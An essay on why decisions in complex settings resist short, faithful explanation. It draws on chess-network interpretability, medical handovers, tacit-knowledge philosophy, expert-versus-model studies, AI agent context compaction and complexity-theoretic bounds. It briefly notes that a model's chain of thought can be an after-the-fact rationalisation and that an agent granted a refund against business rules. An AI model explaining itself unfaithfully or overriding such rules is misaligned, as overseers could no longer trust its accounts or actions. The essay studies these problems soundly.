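# Limits of explaining decisions made in highly complex environments

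## What it means to explain a decision faithfully

Explaining a decision means telling someone, often someone who was not there, why it came out as it did. For example, a surgeon writes up an operation for the next doctor, or an engineer leaves a note on why a change was never made. The person who reads such a note is an *absent reader*, someone who must understand or judge a decision without having been in the situation, usually in less time than the decision took. Little is lost when the situation was simple. But when a decision was good because of many details of one particular situation, it is much less clear that a note of readable length can accurately convey what the decision depended on.

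Most of the experimental evidence on this question comes from AI models, because a researcher can rerun a model from exactly the same starting point, change one thing, and see whether the output changes. Researchers can't do this with a human decision-maker, such as a surgeon. A *decision* is one output, such as a chess move, chosen in one situation. A *policy* is the rule that maps every possible situation to a decision.

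*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) shows a position in which Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine built around a neural network, plays White and has only one winning move. That move is knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn. White's rook then moves to h4, giving checkmate.

In an invented but ordinary case, a software agent (a language model that reads files, runs commands and acts over many steps without a person in between) spends five hours on a bug in a billing program. It writes a fix and the tests pass, but then it drops the fix. It does so because it has found, hours apart, that one customer's invoices still use an old date format and that a nightly job rewrites every invoice with whatever code is current. Together these facts meant that the fix would corrupt that customer's records, though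 either alone would have been harmless. The next morning, the maintainer opens the log and asks why there is no fix.

Real logs of this sort are hard to trace. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that agent runs last dozens or even hundreds of steps and calls tracing them by hand "prohibitively expensive". *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes early errors that persist through later actions and checks, with evidence of their origin scattered across the history. The causal evidence often comes long before the behaviour being explained, according to *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), so reading only the end of the log is often not enough.

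### Inside the decision-maker

A neural network is a long calculation in fixed stages, called *layers*. Each layer takes in numbers from the layer before and computes new ones. The list of numbers a layer computes is an *activation*, and all the activations the network holds at a given moment make up its *internal state*. Leela's network keeps a separate list for each of the 64 squares of the board. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports that each list has 768 numbers and that the network has 15 layers. That comes to about 737,000 numbers for a single move, not counting the intermediate results within each layer. The network's final output is a probability for every legal move. The full engine adds a search program that plays out continuations. Jenner and colleagues studied the network without the search, and it still reaches a rating above 2600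 on the chess site Lichess.

Language models have activations too, and they often produce a *chain of thought*, which is text the model writes step by step on the way to its answer. Sun (2026) recounts in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that researchers introduced it mainly to get better answers. Even a coherent chain may be a rationalisation after the fact. The software agent may leave pages of such text, but the chess network writes none.

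### Three things "why" can ask for

Someone who asks "Why did it play the knight to g6?" may want to know the **cause**, meaning what in the computation produced that output. Jenner and colleagues looked for causes using activation patching. They ran the network on the real position, then on a board with one small change, such as a piece added or removed. Then they copied the activation of one square at one layer from the altered run into the original run and let the calculation finish. If the winning move's probability collapses, that activation carried information the decision depended on. In the early layers of the knight example, the square that matters most is h6, where the two boards differ. In the middle layers it is h4, where the rook will land two half-moves later, and near the end it is g6. Information about a later rook move is therefore part of the cause of the knight move. The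 pattern held on average over some 22,500 puzzles. At layer 10, patching the square where that future move lands had an average effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to 13% in the correct move's probability. Apart from the altered square and the square of the move itself, the most influential other square averaged a drop from 50% to only about 37%.

The same question can also be a request for the move's *justification*, the reasons it is a good move. For example, the knight moves to g6, a pawn takes it, and the rook moves to h4 and gives mate. Anyone with a board can check this line without knowing anything about the network. The line would justify the move just as well if someone had played it by accident.

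The question can also be about **what the decision-maker would do if details changed**. If a black piece were placed where it could capture on h4, the mate would no longer work. Whether Leela would still give up its knight depends on the network, not just on the rules of chess. Jenner and colleagues chose altered boards where each change had a large effect on Leela's preferred move but a small one on the output of a smaller, weaker version of it, even though the merits of the moves had changed identically for both networks.

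On the philosopher James Woodward's account, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes up, a causal explanation is a set of claims about what would happen if someone altered the state in question. Patching is then a way to answer what-if questions about the inside of the network. The maintainer's what-if questions are mostly about the outside, such as whether the agent would have kept the fix if that customer had already moved to the new date format. A rough equivalent of patching for agents works on the written record. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) describes deleting one sentence at a time from an agent's history and measuring how far the probability of its action shifts. In its example, a stored memory of positive feedback for an earlier refund causes an agent to grant a refund against normal business rules, but does not justify doing so.

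In Leela, too, the cause of a move can differ from what would justify it. Sandmann and colleagues read out, layer by layer, which move the network would choose if the calculation stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the winning move was the top choice at some intermediate layer but not at the output. In 87.3% of these the winning line involves a sacrifice, much like the knight on g6, and in 68.3% the network replaced the right move with a quiet one. The network also estimates who will win, and in 97.0% of these puzzles that estimate was higher after the winning move than after the move it chose. A learned preference for safe play in the late layers seems to have displaced the winning move. When the researchers pushed the activations the other way, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. They measured "safety" with hand-written terms from another chess program and do not claim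 to have the exact mechanism. Still, a commentator who explained one of the quiet moves by a concern for the king would be close to the actual cause but would not have justified the move. The engine does find the winning moves when it searches enough, so the answer to a what-if question also depends on whether the question is about the network or the engine.

### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) provides the standard vocabulary. An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the decision, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. The paper's example of an explanation that is plausible but not faithful comes from a text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then comments on another model's outputs. Its comments will sound right because it learned to imitate those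 explanations, but nothing ties them to the other model's calculation. The paper also describes a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation of this kind, and takes it for the model's actual reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind.

Justifying a decision is also different from explaining it faithfully. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the researcher Oana-Maria Camburu, who warns against confusing faithfulness with sound argument for the right answer. The mating line is a sound argument that any chess player will find convincing, but finding out whether it was also faithful required looking inside the network. A network could in principle sacrifice knights because this usually works when the pieces form certain patterns, without representing any rook move. The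 patching results are evidence against that for the puzzles tested, which the researchers had filtered for difficulty and for Leela getting them right. The researchers do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human approval cannot measure faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. Better performance by users does not measure it either. The two researchers imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with these highlights than without them, but every highlight would be false as a statement about what the model relied on. Their follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), lists justification and persuasion among the ordinary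 purposes of human explanation, which helps explain why convincing text so easily passes for true text. A proper check must be one that an explanation can fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* recalls explanation methods whose output stays the same after researchers randomise the model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, which shows that the output cannot be about the model.

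Explanations also differ in reach: a *local* explanation covers one decision or those near it, while a *global* explanation covers the whole policy. The mating line is a local explanation, and an account of what Leela will do on any board would be a global one. Answering what-if questions requires a more global explanation, because each further change to the board creates a new situation. An explanation that is faithful within a small neighbourhood can be wrong outside it.

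### When tests of faithfulness disagree

There is no single agreed test of whether an explanation is faithful, even for one decision. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately reflects the model's behaviour for a particular input. It then gives a small example in which a different explanation scores best on each of three established tests. A model gives an input with four features a score of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Each of the three rival explanations gives every feature an importance value, in effect naming the two features with the highest values as the ones that mattered.

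| Explanation (importance values) | Features named | Error in predicting the single-feature drops (lower is better) | Score lost when only the named features stay (lower is better) | Score lost when the named features go (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

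Explanation A exactly matches the drop in score from removing any single feature, but it comes last on both other tests because the features work together. Removing feature 1 lowers the score by 12 points, yet features 1 and 2 by themselves give only 1 point out of 20.

Shanklin and colleagues think faithfulness is still meaningful, because an explanation is true or false of the model once its claim is specified. "These two features mattered" could mean that the output depends on them or that they suffice to produce it, and these claims require different tests. The explanation's use should determine which claim it makes, and their main example shows why this matters. A US lender that refuses credit must state its principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score but add nothing separately, while late payments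 independently add 3 and recent credit inquiries 2.5. A common method splits the joint effect into 2 points each, so a notice with room for two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy use would remove the full 4 points, more than correcting either reason on the notice. If the record of credit use was a mistake, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it. Measuring each factor by the effect of changing it alone also fails when either of two faults is enough to trigger a penalty, because correcting one changes nothing and so neither is named.

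The maintainer's question is similar. "Because of the date format" and "because of the nightly job" are both true answers, but either one alone is misleading.

Explanations in ordinary language fare no better. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) had four language models explain answers to questions from six datasets, then ran two automatic faithfulness tests on the explanations. One test averages three separate scores. The other slightly rewrites the explanation to support a different answer, gives it to the model with the question, and counts the original as faithful if the model switches. About half of the explanations passed one test and failed the other. Some of this disagreement arises because the researchers counted only the top quarter on the averaged score as faithful, which forces conflicts wherever the rewriting test passes many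 more. But the direction of the disagreement was consistent across models within each dataset, so the tests seem more likely to be measuring different things than to be disagreeing by chance. Sun reached a similar view of the tests for chains of thought.

### The argument for a limit

With these terms in place, the case against faithful summaries is short.

1. In a complex environment, a good decision depends on many details jointly.
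2. An absent reader can take in only a short account.
3. No short account preserves what the decision depended on.

Therefore no faithful summary of such a decision exists for that reader.

Leela gives some support to the opening premise. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) reports that the network considers more than one branch of play and moves up to the seventh half-move ahead, though the signal is weak at that distance. A piece on the wrong square anywhere along those lines can change which move is best. The word "jointly" is important because if each detail contributed separately, a summary could list the largest contributions and drop the rest with a known loss of accuracy. The four-feature model shows what happens to that procedure when details interact.

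The premise about the reader is true almost by definition, because a maintainer with the time to read the whole log and the background to follow it would not need a summary.

Jacovi and Goldberg, who call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn", supply most of the reasoning for the remaining premise. An explanation approximates the reasoning process, so it loses information by definition, and by the pigeonhole principle there will be inputs on which the explanation and the model differ. The same principle applies to summaries. There are far fewer short texts than ways for a decision to depend on its details, so different patterns of dependence must share the same text, and the reader cannot tell which pattern was the real one. Formal definitions of a complete explanation turn this into a question about length.

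One main reply is to look outside the summary for the missing part. The decision-maker may still be available to answer questions, in which case the maintainer could ask the agent about the dropped fix. If the decision-maker is a model, its chain of thought and activations may also be on file, so someone could examine its internal state at the step where it gave up. The other main reply is to accept that the summary is partial and ask how much it preserves, and for which purpose. Jacovi and Goldberg take this second approach. They want faithfulness measured by degree rather than as a yes or no, for particular models and tasks or for particular regions of the input, so that researchers can say when an explanation is faithful enough to use.

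## What a person who was not there is missing

The argument against faithful summaries starts from the premise that a good decision in a complex environment depends on many details in combination. People often make the same claim about their own decisions when they say "you had to be there". Sometimes they mean only that the listener lacks facts that someone could have written down. They may also mean that they knew the circumstances of one time and place in more detail than any report would include, or that the decision took a skill they cannot put into rules. A longer summary can supply the missing facts, but it conveys less of the knowledge of circumstances and may convey none of the skill. Psychologists have also tested the possibility that the listener is missing nothing that made the decision better.

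### Facts that nobody wrote down

A doctor who takes over a hospital ward at night was not there for the day's decisions and has little time to read about them. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* describes her as responsible for more patients, most of whom she doesn't know, with less supervision from senior doctors.

I-PASS is a fixed format for this handover. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action items, situational awareness and contingency planning, and synthesis by the receiver, in which the incoming doctor repeats back what she has understood. Amy Starmer and colleagues introduced the format, together with training, in nine programmes for junior doctors in the United States and Canada. Their study, published in 2014, compared 10,740 admissions from before and after the change. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff*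 reports the result as 23% fewer medical errors and 30% fewer preventable adverse events, meaning harm that better care would have avoided. Spoken handovers took about two and a half minutes per patient in both periods, so the improvement did not come from talking for longer.

The study had no parallel group of hospitals that kept the old handover, so other changes may account for some of the improvement. Better notes don't always lead to measurably better outcomes. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, analysed 705 electronic handovers. Eight of nine quality elements were better 18 months after the intervention, but there was no statistically significant difference in readmissions within 30 or 90 days.

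A longer patient summary would not replace two parts of the handover format. In contingency planning, the outgoing doctor answers questions in advance, such as what to do if a fever returns. The incoming doctor also repeats the handover back, which lets the outgoing doctor catch misunderstandings that the author of a written note cannot.

A fixed format works well when people know beforehand which facts the next reader will need. Doctors have seen many patients with fevers, so they know what to record about the next one. A handover form for a billing program is unlikely to have a box for one customer's old date format, because few people would foresee the need for it.

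### Knowledge of time and place

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning on the ground that much useful knowledge is about particular circumstances rather than general rules. A shipper, for example, knows which cargo ships would otherwise sail half empty, and almost everyone has some knowledge of this kind that others lack. Each such fact would fit into a sentence, but a planning board would have to work from statistics. Hayek pointed out that statistics lump together items that differ in location or quality, and that these differences may be very significant for the specific decision. He concluded that the people who know the circumstances should make the decision.

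More detailed statistics would preserve more of the differences, but they would only partly solve the problem. Whoever compiles them has to choose the details before knowing what decision they will be used for, and some circumstances will have changed by the time the report arrives.

Hayek's own remedy was the price system, which passes on even less information. In his example, tin becomes scarcer, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it. They can do this without knowing whether a source of tin has been lost or someone has found a new use for the metal. But the price doesn't include the reason for the change, and the maintainer who asks why there is no fix needs a reason.

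The maintainer does have one advantage over Hayek's planner. The decision has already been made, so someone can pick out the facts that turned out to matter, and in the billing case there are only two. Hayek's argument is therefore a bigger problem for someone making the next decision from a distance than for someone trying to understand the last one.

### Skill that its holder cannot put into rules

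The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People can recognise a familiar face among thousands without being able to say how. A witness can give the police a useful likeness by choosing from pictures of noses and mouths, but cannot explain how they judge whether each picture matches the face they remember.

Some apparent skill of this kind is knowledge of facts that nobody had yet written down. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter (1993) interviewed nurses in intensive care units for newborns who could spot a dangerous infection before blood tests confirmed it. The nurses could not at first describe how they did it, but when asked about particular incidents, they identified a list of signs, some of which had not appeared in the medical literature. A good interviewer can recover part of what an expert's first account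 leaves out.

John McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979) makes the stronger claim that for some good judgment, there is no complete set of rules for an interviewer to find. McDowell is writing about virtue, such as a kind person's ability to see what a situation calls for. He argues that if someone tried to write that person's outlook down as rules, however subtle, cases would keep turning up in which following them mechanically gave the wrong answer.

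McDowell argues that judgment with no rule behind it can be more than a series of hunches. He uses Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who learns to keep adding 2, continues correctly up to 1000, and then writes 1004 and 1008, convinced that this is going on in the same way. The pupil could misunderstand any further instruction too. So even in arithmetic, the wording of a rule does not guarantee that someone will know how to continue, and the lack of a formula for kindness does not make kindness arbitrary.

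McDowell's argument is about the whole policy, so a kind person may still be able to explain one decision briefly and faithfully, for example by saying "I changed the subject because she was embarrassed". That explanation doesn't say when embarrassment should count for less, such as when the woman needs to hear a warning. Adding exceptions makes the account longer but, on McDowell's view, never complete. A reader who already shares the kind person's sensitivity needs only the short version, while other readers will have to acquire that sensitivity through examples and practice.

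The argument does not show how often a good set of rules would go wrong. That matters more to someone who has to rely on the rules than whether the set could ever be complete.

### When experts must give reasons to outsiders

C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Transparency is Surveillance* (2022) that asking experts to explain a decision can change the decision itself, not only the account of it. He starts from the philosopher Onora O'Neill's complaint that people may distort the truth when they know that everything they write will become public. In a passage Nguyen quotes, she says that head teachers and employers "may write blandly uninformative reports and references". In O'Neill's cases, the expert decides for one reason and publishes another, so the explanation is unfaithful.

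Nguyen also argues that having to justify actions to the public limits experts who remain honest. An expert's reasons often make sense only to people with similar training. If the expert must justify every action to the public, the safe course is to choose only actions whose reasons the public can follow, which excludes some of the best actions. Suppose the billing company allowed its agent to withhold a fix only when a test failed. Anyone could check the agent's reasons, but the fix that corrupts invoices would have gone out because its tests passed.

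If a rule limits a decision to three public criteria, a short explanation of that decision can be completely faithful. An institution could therefore make its explanations more faithful by making worse decisions, and a test of faithfulness alone would not detect that the decisions had become worse.

Nguyen accepts that transparency exposes corruption and bias, and he expects a painful compromise between transparency and expert judgment. The best reply to him is that outsiders cannot distinguish an expert whose good reasons are hard to express from one who has no good reasons, and the experts themselves may not know which they are. Other experts can often judge better. A surgeon who must explain an operation to other surgeons still has to answer for it, but she can give reasons that a layperson couldn't follow. Review by peers helps less when the whole profession shares a bias, but outsiders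 can still compare the experts' decisions with the outcomes if there are enough decisions.

### When a simple rule does better than the expert

Psychologists have made that comparison many times. In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinical psychologists who had judged whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. They all worked from the same 11 scores on a personality test. Goldberg modeled each psychologist with the weighted sum of the scores that best reproduced that person's judgments, without using the patients' real diagnoses. The average correlation with the real diagnoses was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for their models. The difference is small, but each model contained only the psychologist's own typical weighting of the scores.

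This method is known as judgmental bootstrapping. A formula called the lens model equation explains how a crude copy can beat the original:

accuracy of the judge = G × E × J + C × √(1 − E²) × √(1 − J²)

Here E is how well a weighted sum of the cues can predict the outcome, and J is how well a weighted sum can reproduce the judge's judgments. G is the correlation between those two sums, and measures whether the judge weights the cues sensibly. C is the correlation between the parts of the outcome and of the judgments that the sums don't account for, so any insight beyond the weights would appear there. The model of the judge has an accuracy of G × E. This omits the term containing C, but it also omits J, which lowers the judge's own accuracy when the judge is inconsistent.

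If G, E and J are all 0.8 and C is zero, the judge's accuracy is 0.51 and the model's is 0.64. To match the model, the judge would need a C of about 0.36, which means the judge's departures from the usual weighting would have to follow the outcome fairly closely.

Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth's 2008 meta-analysis, *Determinants of Linear Judgment*, covers 249 task environments from 86 articles. Replacing judges with models of their own judgments improved accuracy on average, but not in every environment.

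These results count against some claims that "you had to be there". A psychologist's claim that a diagnosis rested on a subtle reading of the whole profile can be tested, because the subtle part should make the predictions more accurate. In Goldberg's data, removing everything except the weights usually made the predictions slightly better, so an absent reader who had only the weights would have missed nothing useful for predicting the diagnosis. The weights would still not faithfully explain any one judgment, because they omit whatever made the psychologist depart from them that day. Any simple model that replaces a complicated one can likewise predict well without faithfully explaining individual decisions.

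The comparison works only for repeated cases with fixed cues and known outcomes. Someone had already decided which 11 scores to collect. A weighted sum cannot use a cue that nobody has listed, and the billing agent's decision depended on two such cues. Even if both had been listed, a sum would handle them badly, because it adds their effects separately and each was harmless without the other. Goldberg's result therefore weakens the premise for decisions that people make hundreds of times from the same form, but not for one-off decisions like this.

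In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who had long disagreed about expert intuition, set out when it deserves trust. The environment must contain stable links between cues and outcomes, and the expert must have had a chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses and firefighters can meet both conditions, but stock pickers and long-range political forecasters generally don't. Kahneman and Klein warn that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold. A reader who was not there and cannot follow the expert's reasons can still ask about the environment and the feedback.

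### When an AI agent hands over to a successor

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long-running agent approaches that limit, the software around it usually performs *context compaction*, in which a model summarizes the history, the software discards the original, and the agent continues from the summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that the model no longer receives anything the summary omits. The agent is then in much the same position as a reader who was not there, and researchers can rerun it with different summaries.

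*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an agent could continue a task from a summary of its earlier work. It used 200 web search, programming and office tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts. The researchers stopped a successful run of each task partway through and had each of twelve models summarise the history at 10% of its length. The agent then had as many actions to finish the task as the original run had still needed. It succeeded 56.7% of the time on average, and 68.5% with the best summariser. More than nine in ten failures came from running out of actions, so the score partly measures how much work the agent had to repeat. The summaries preserved 69.1% of the items the agent needed to continue, omitted 25.3% and distorted 5.6%, according to a language model's labels, some of which the researchers checked by hand.

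*T1* (2026) describes an extreme case of repeated work. In one training campaign, 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed, which left agents with only a short fragment of their history, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30. Compacting the history sometimes helps, though. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), it raised GPT-5.4's score on one benchmark by 6.4 points, while some weaker agents fell into repetitive loops more often.

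When an agent's history is compacted, what it loses depends on what is stored elsewhere. Chen and colleagues found that programming runs succeeded more often when compaction came late (86.1%) than when it came early (64.0%), because finished work was already in the files. Search runs succeeded less often when it came late (34.6%) than when it came early (52.9%), because their findings existed only in the history.

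*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern. For two models that can read about a million tokens (word fragments) at once, task scores hardly depended on how early compaction began. But one set of tasks came with three rules, such as not using the internet, and the first summary left out 0.92 rules on average. The tenth left out 1.93, despite instructions to include constraints. In 44 real sessions with users, summaries lost 6.2% of the requirements for what to build and 36.8% of the instructions about what to leave alone.

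A dropped fix, like an instruction to leave something alone, leaves no trace in the code. Only the history shows why the fix is absent. Even when a summary includes that reason, the wording can matter. One search task from Chen and colleagues required an article with seven authors, and before compaction the agent had rejected a promising candidate because it had eight. All twelve summaries included that author count. Four didn't suggest checking the article again, and all four of those runs succeeded. The other eight left the rejection open to question, and five of those runs used up all 39 remaining actions.

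A billing note that reads "the fix passes its tests; one customer has an old date format" would leave the question open in the same way, whereas "Do not apply this fix", followed by both reasons, would settle it. This example is not typical, since at most 3.6% of failed runs had a summary that dropped or reopened a settled question. In nearly half of failed runs, the summary presented an open guess as settled.

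Such guesses can do a lot of damage. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, the agent was carrying out a specific entry in a summary, and 22 of those entries had no support in anything the environment had returned. *Handoff Debt* (2026) gives an example of a note that could make such entries easier to notice by separating recorded facts, such as the changed files and the latest test result, from the previous agent's account of the problem. Much like I-PASS, the note has fixed headings, including one for remaining uncertainty. It has no heading for rejected options, where the reason for the dropped fix would belong.

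Compaction, which replaces part of an agent's history with a summary, can change the agent's behaviour even when every fact remains available. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulated apps whose contents the agent could look up again. The study sampled the agent's next action many times and measured how far its choices moved from those it made with the full history. On a scale where 0 means no difference, the shift was 0.149 when the latest events were kept word for word, 0.233 when they were included only in the summary, and 0.289 when they were missing. The experiments do not fully separate the effects of omitted information, distorted information, and the agent's poor use of what the summary did contain.

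Facts are hardest to pass on when nobody has noticed yet that they matter. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), agents worked one after another, and each left a 300-character note for the next. Some rules of their environment took several agents to work out. The notes contained conclusions but omitted observations that no single agent could yet interpret, so the next agent could not combine those observations with its own. Longer notes helped, but rewording the request for a note did not. When the writer used the full record instead of the previous note, the two strongest models regained 70% and 82% of the loss in the environments where it was largest, with notes no longer than before.

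*KVMem* (2026) applies the pigeonhole argument to compaction and concludes that nobody can guarantee a summary will keep the right details without knowing what later steps will need. *You don't need long context* (2026) distinguishes what a model must have in its context from what it could look up in a stored history. Storage alone has had mixed results. When Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file, scores did not measurably improve, and one model's score on one benchmark fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. *When the harness decides success* (2026) cites a study of coding agents in which making removed text recoverable did not improve accuracy. There may have been little to recover in these tasks, since most of what the agents needed was already in their working files.

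Suppose the billing agent had handed its work to a successor after three hours, when it had found the old date format but not the nightly job. The format was harmless by itself, so a short handover note might well have left it out. The successor could then have found the nightly job, also harmless by itself, and released the fix without knowing about the format. A stored log would have helped only if the successor had a reason to search it for date formats or read all of it before the release.

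## How short a complete explanation can be

Handover notes lose information because they have to be short. The compaction experiments measured notes that particular models wrote, and a better writer might have lost less. The third premise of the argument against faithful summaries is the stronger claim that no short account, whoever writes it, preserves what the decision depended on. This is a claim about length, and a branch of mathematics deals with how short a description can be.

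*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) estimates how much a reader can take in by assuming a reading speed of 238 words a minute, which comes to about 4 billion bits in a year of reading day and night. A bit is a single 0 or 1, and a character of plain English text takes seven. At that speed, a ten-minute note holds about 77,000 bits. A language model with 7 billion weights, which is small by 2026 standards, takes up 28 billion bits even with each weight rounded to 4 bits. The weights and source code describe the model's behaviour completely, but reading them would take seven years.

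### The shortest program that does the same thing

File size is a poor measure of how much there is to explain, because a long file can be repetitive. The string 01 repeated a million times has two million characters, but a one-line program can print it. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. For a policy, that program must give the policy's output for every input.

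The choice of programming language changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount, because a program in one language can begin with a translator for another. Most strings have no description much shorter than themselves. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. This is the pigeonhole principle used in Jacovi and Goldberg's argument.

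Kolmogorov complexity is awkward to use in practice because no program can compute it for every object. Writing a short program for a policy shows that the policy is simple. But when nobody has found one, there is usually no way to prove that none exists, so the claim that a policy is complex tends to remain an assumption. The measure also ignores how long the program takes to run, which matters a lot in chess.

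### Explanations as simpler policies

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) uses Kolmogorov complexity to define what an explanation can achieve. It treats an AI system as a function f that turns inputs into outputs. An explanation is a second function g that takes the same inputs, gives the same kind of output, and is simple enough for a person to understand, meaning that its complexity is at most some limit k. The person uses g to predict what f will do. For a lender's credit model, g might be "refuse anyone with two late payments".

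Rao then defines two functions that describe the trade-off between an explanation's length and its error. The error function gives the smallest error that any explanation of at most k bits can have. The complexity function gives the smallest number of bits needed to bring the error down to a chosen level δ. The error can be either the average over the inputs that occur or the largest error on any single input.

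Rao's *complexity gap theorem* states that any explanation g significantly simpler than f must differ from f on at least one input. If g agreed with f everywhere, the short program for g would also compute f, so f would be no more complex than g.

The theorem is correct but close to a restatement of the definition, and it guarantees very little. An explanation that was wrong about one input in a trillion would satisfy it. Rao also claims that every explanation simpler than f has an average error above zero, which is false when some inputs never occur. Suppose a billing program has elaborate rules for a currency that none of its customers use. An explanation that leaves those rules out is shorter than the program and exactly right about every invoice the company will send. Rao's proof assumes, in effect, that adding the missing rules back would barely lengthen the explanation.

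Rao makes a sound and useful point for regulators: if a regulation sets both a maximum length and a maximum error, there may be no explanation of a given model that meets both limits, however hard the company tries. Rao's stronger conclusion, that no legal framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error at the same time, needs similar care. It requires the error to become substantial as the model becomes more complex, but the gap theorem guarantees only a single wrong answer, which many regulators would call negligible.

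### How length grows with the number of details

Bounding the length of an explanation requires some assumption about the policy. Rao assumes that the policy outputs a number, such as a risk score, and has d inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. The policy is also assumed to be *L-Lipschitz*, which means that changing the inputs by a distance r changes the output by at most L × r. L is in effect a limit on the function's slope.

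One way to explain this policy is to cut the space of inputs into a grid with m cells along each side and list the policy's output at the centre of every cell. No point in a cell is further than √d/(2m) from the centre, so the list is never wrong by more than L√d/(2m). To keep the error to δ, m has to be at least L√d/(2δ). With a slope limit of 1 and an allowed error of 0.1, the list grows like this:

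| Inputs (d) | Cells along each side (m) | Cells in the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 64 |
| 3 | 9 | 729 |
| 5 | 12 | 248,832 |
| 10 | 16 | about 1.1 trillion |

Even at one bit per cell, the list for ten inputs would take more than 270 years to read.

This is only an upper limit, though. It is the length of the explanation one clumsy method produces, and a particular policy may have a much shorter one. Premise 3 needs a lower limit, and Rao claims that for every function within the slope limit, an explanation of k bits has a worst error of at least roughly L/2^(k/d). A policy that always outputs 0.5 is a counterexample, because it is within the slope limit and "always 0.5" explains it with no error. Rao's proof confuses the number of possible explanations with the number of values each one can take. There are at most about 2^(k+1) explanations of up to k bits, and Rao infers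 that each can take at most that many different values. But "output the first input" is a very short explanation that takes infinitely many values.

A sound lower limit on explanation length applies to the hardest functions within the slope limit. With the slope limit still at 1 and the allowed error at 0.1, dividing each side into four gives 4^d cells. In each cell, independently of the others, the output either rises to a cone-shaped peak of 0.125 at the centre or falls to a matching pit of −0.125. Two functions that differ in any cell are 0.25 apart at its centre, so no single explanation can be within 0.1 of both. Each function therefore needs its own explanation, and because there are too few short programs for all of them, most need about 4^d bits. That is 16 bits for two inputs and just over a million for ten, which would take more than two hours to read.

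This growth therefore occurs for policies in which every region of the input space behaves independently of the others. There is some reason to doubt that a given AI model is like this, because real inputs tend to bunch together. Income and credit limit, for example, usually rise together. Rao shows that the exponent then depends on the number of dimensions the data actually occupy. If data with 1,000 recorded inputs lie close to a 10-dimensional surface, the exponent falls from 1,000 to 10. That makes the explanation far shorter, but the grid for ten inputs was already unreadable.

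### One decision at a time

An absent reader usually wants to know about one decision, so a local explanation might be enough. Rao also bounds the length of a local explanation. If the reader cares only about inputs within δ/L of the actual one, a single number is enough, because the output can't change by more than δ over that distance. In the example above, "the score here is 0.7" is correct to within 0.1 for every input up to 0.1 away.

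For larger neighbourhoods, Rao claims that the length grows only with the logarithm of Lr/δ, where r is the radius. The proof divides the neighbourhood into small regions and describes a program that finds the region containing an input and returns that region's value. But the proof doesn't count the space needed to store those values. If the neighbourhood covers every possible input, the local explanation becomes a global one, which can take a million bits, as the peaks and pits show.

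The remaining guarantee applies to very small neighbourhoods, and the explanation it guarantees only reports the output. Many hard-to-explain decisions also lack the smoothness that the guarantee needs. For example, one customer's date format alone changed the billing agent's decision from releasing the fix to dropping it.

Engineers often use short explanations such as *feature attributions*, which give each input an importance value. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues studied methods whose values must add up to the difference between the model's output and its output on some baseline input. They showed that, for models as flexible as neural networks, using these values can be no better than guessing when the question is, for example, whether a small increase in one input would raise or lower the output.

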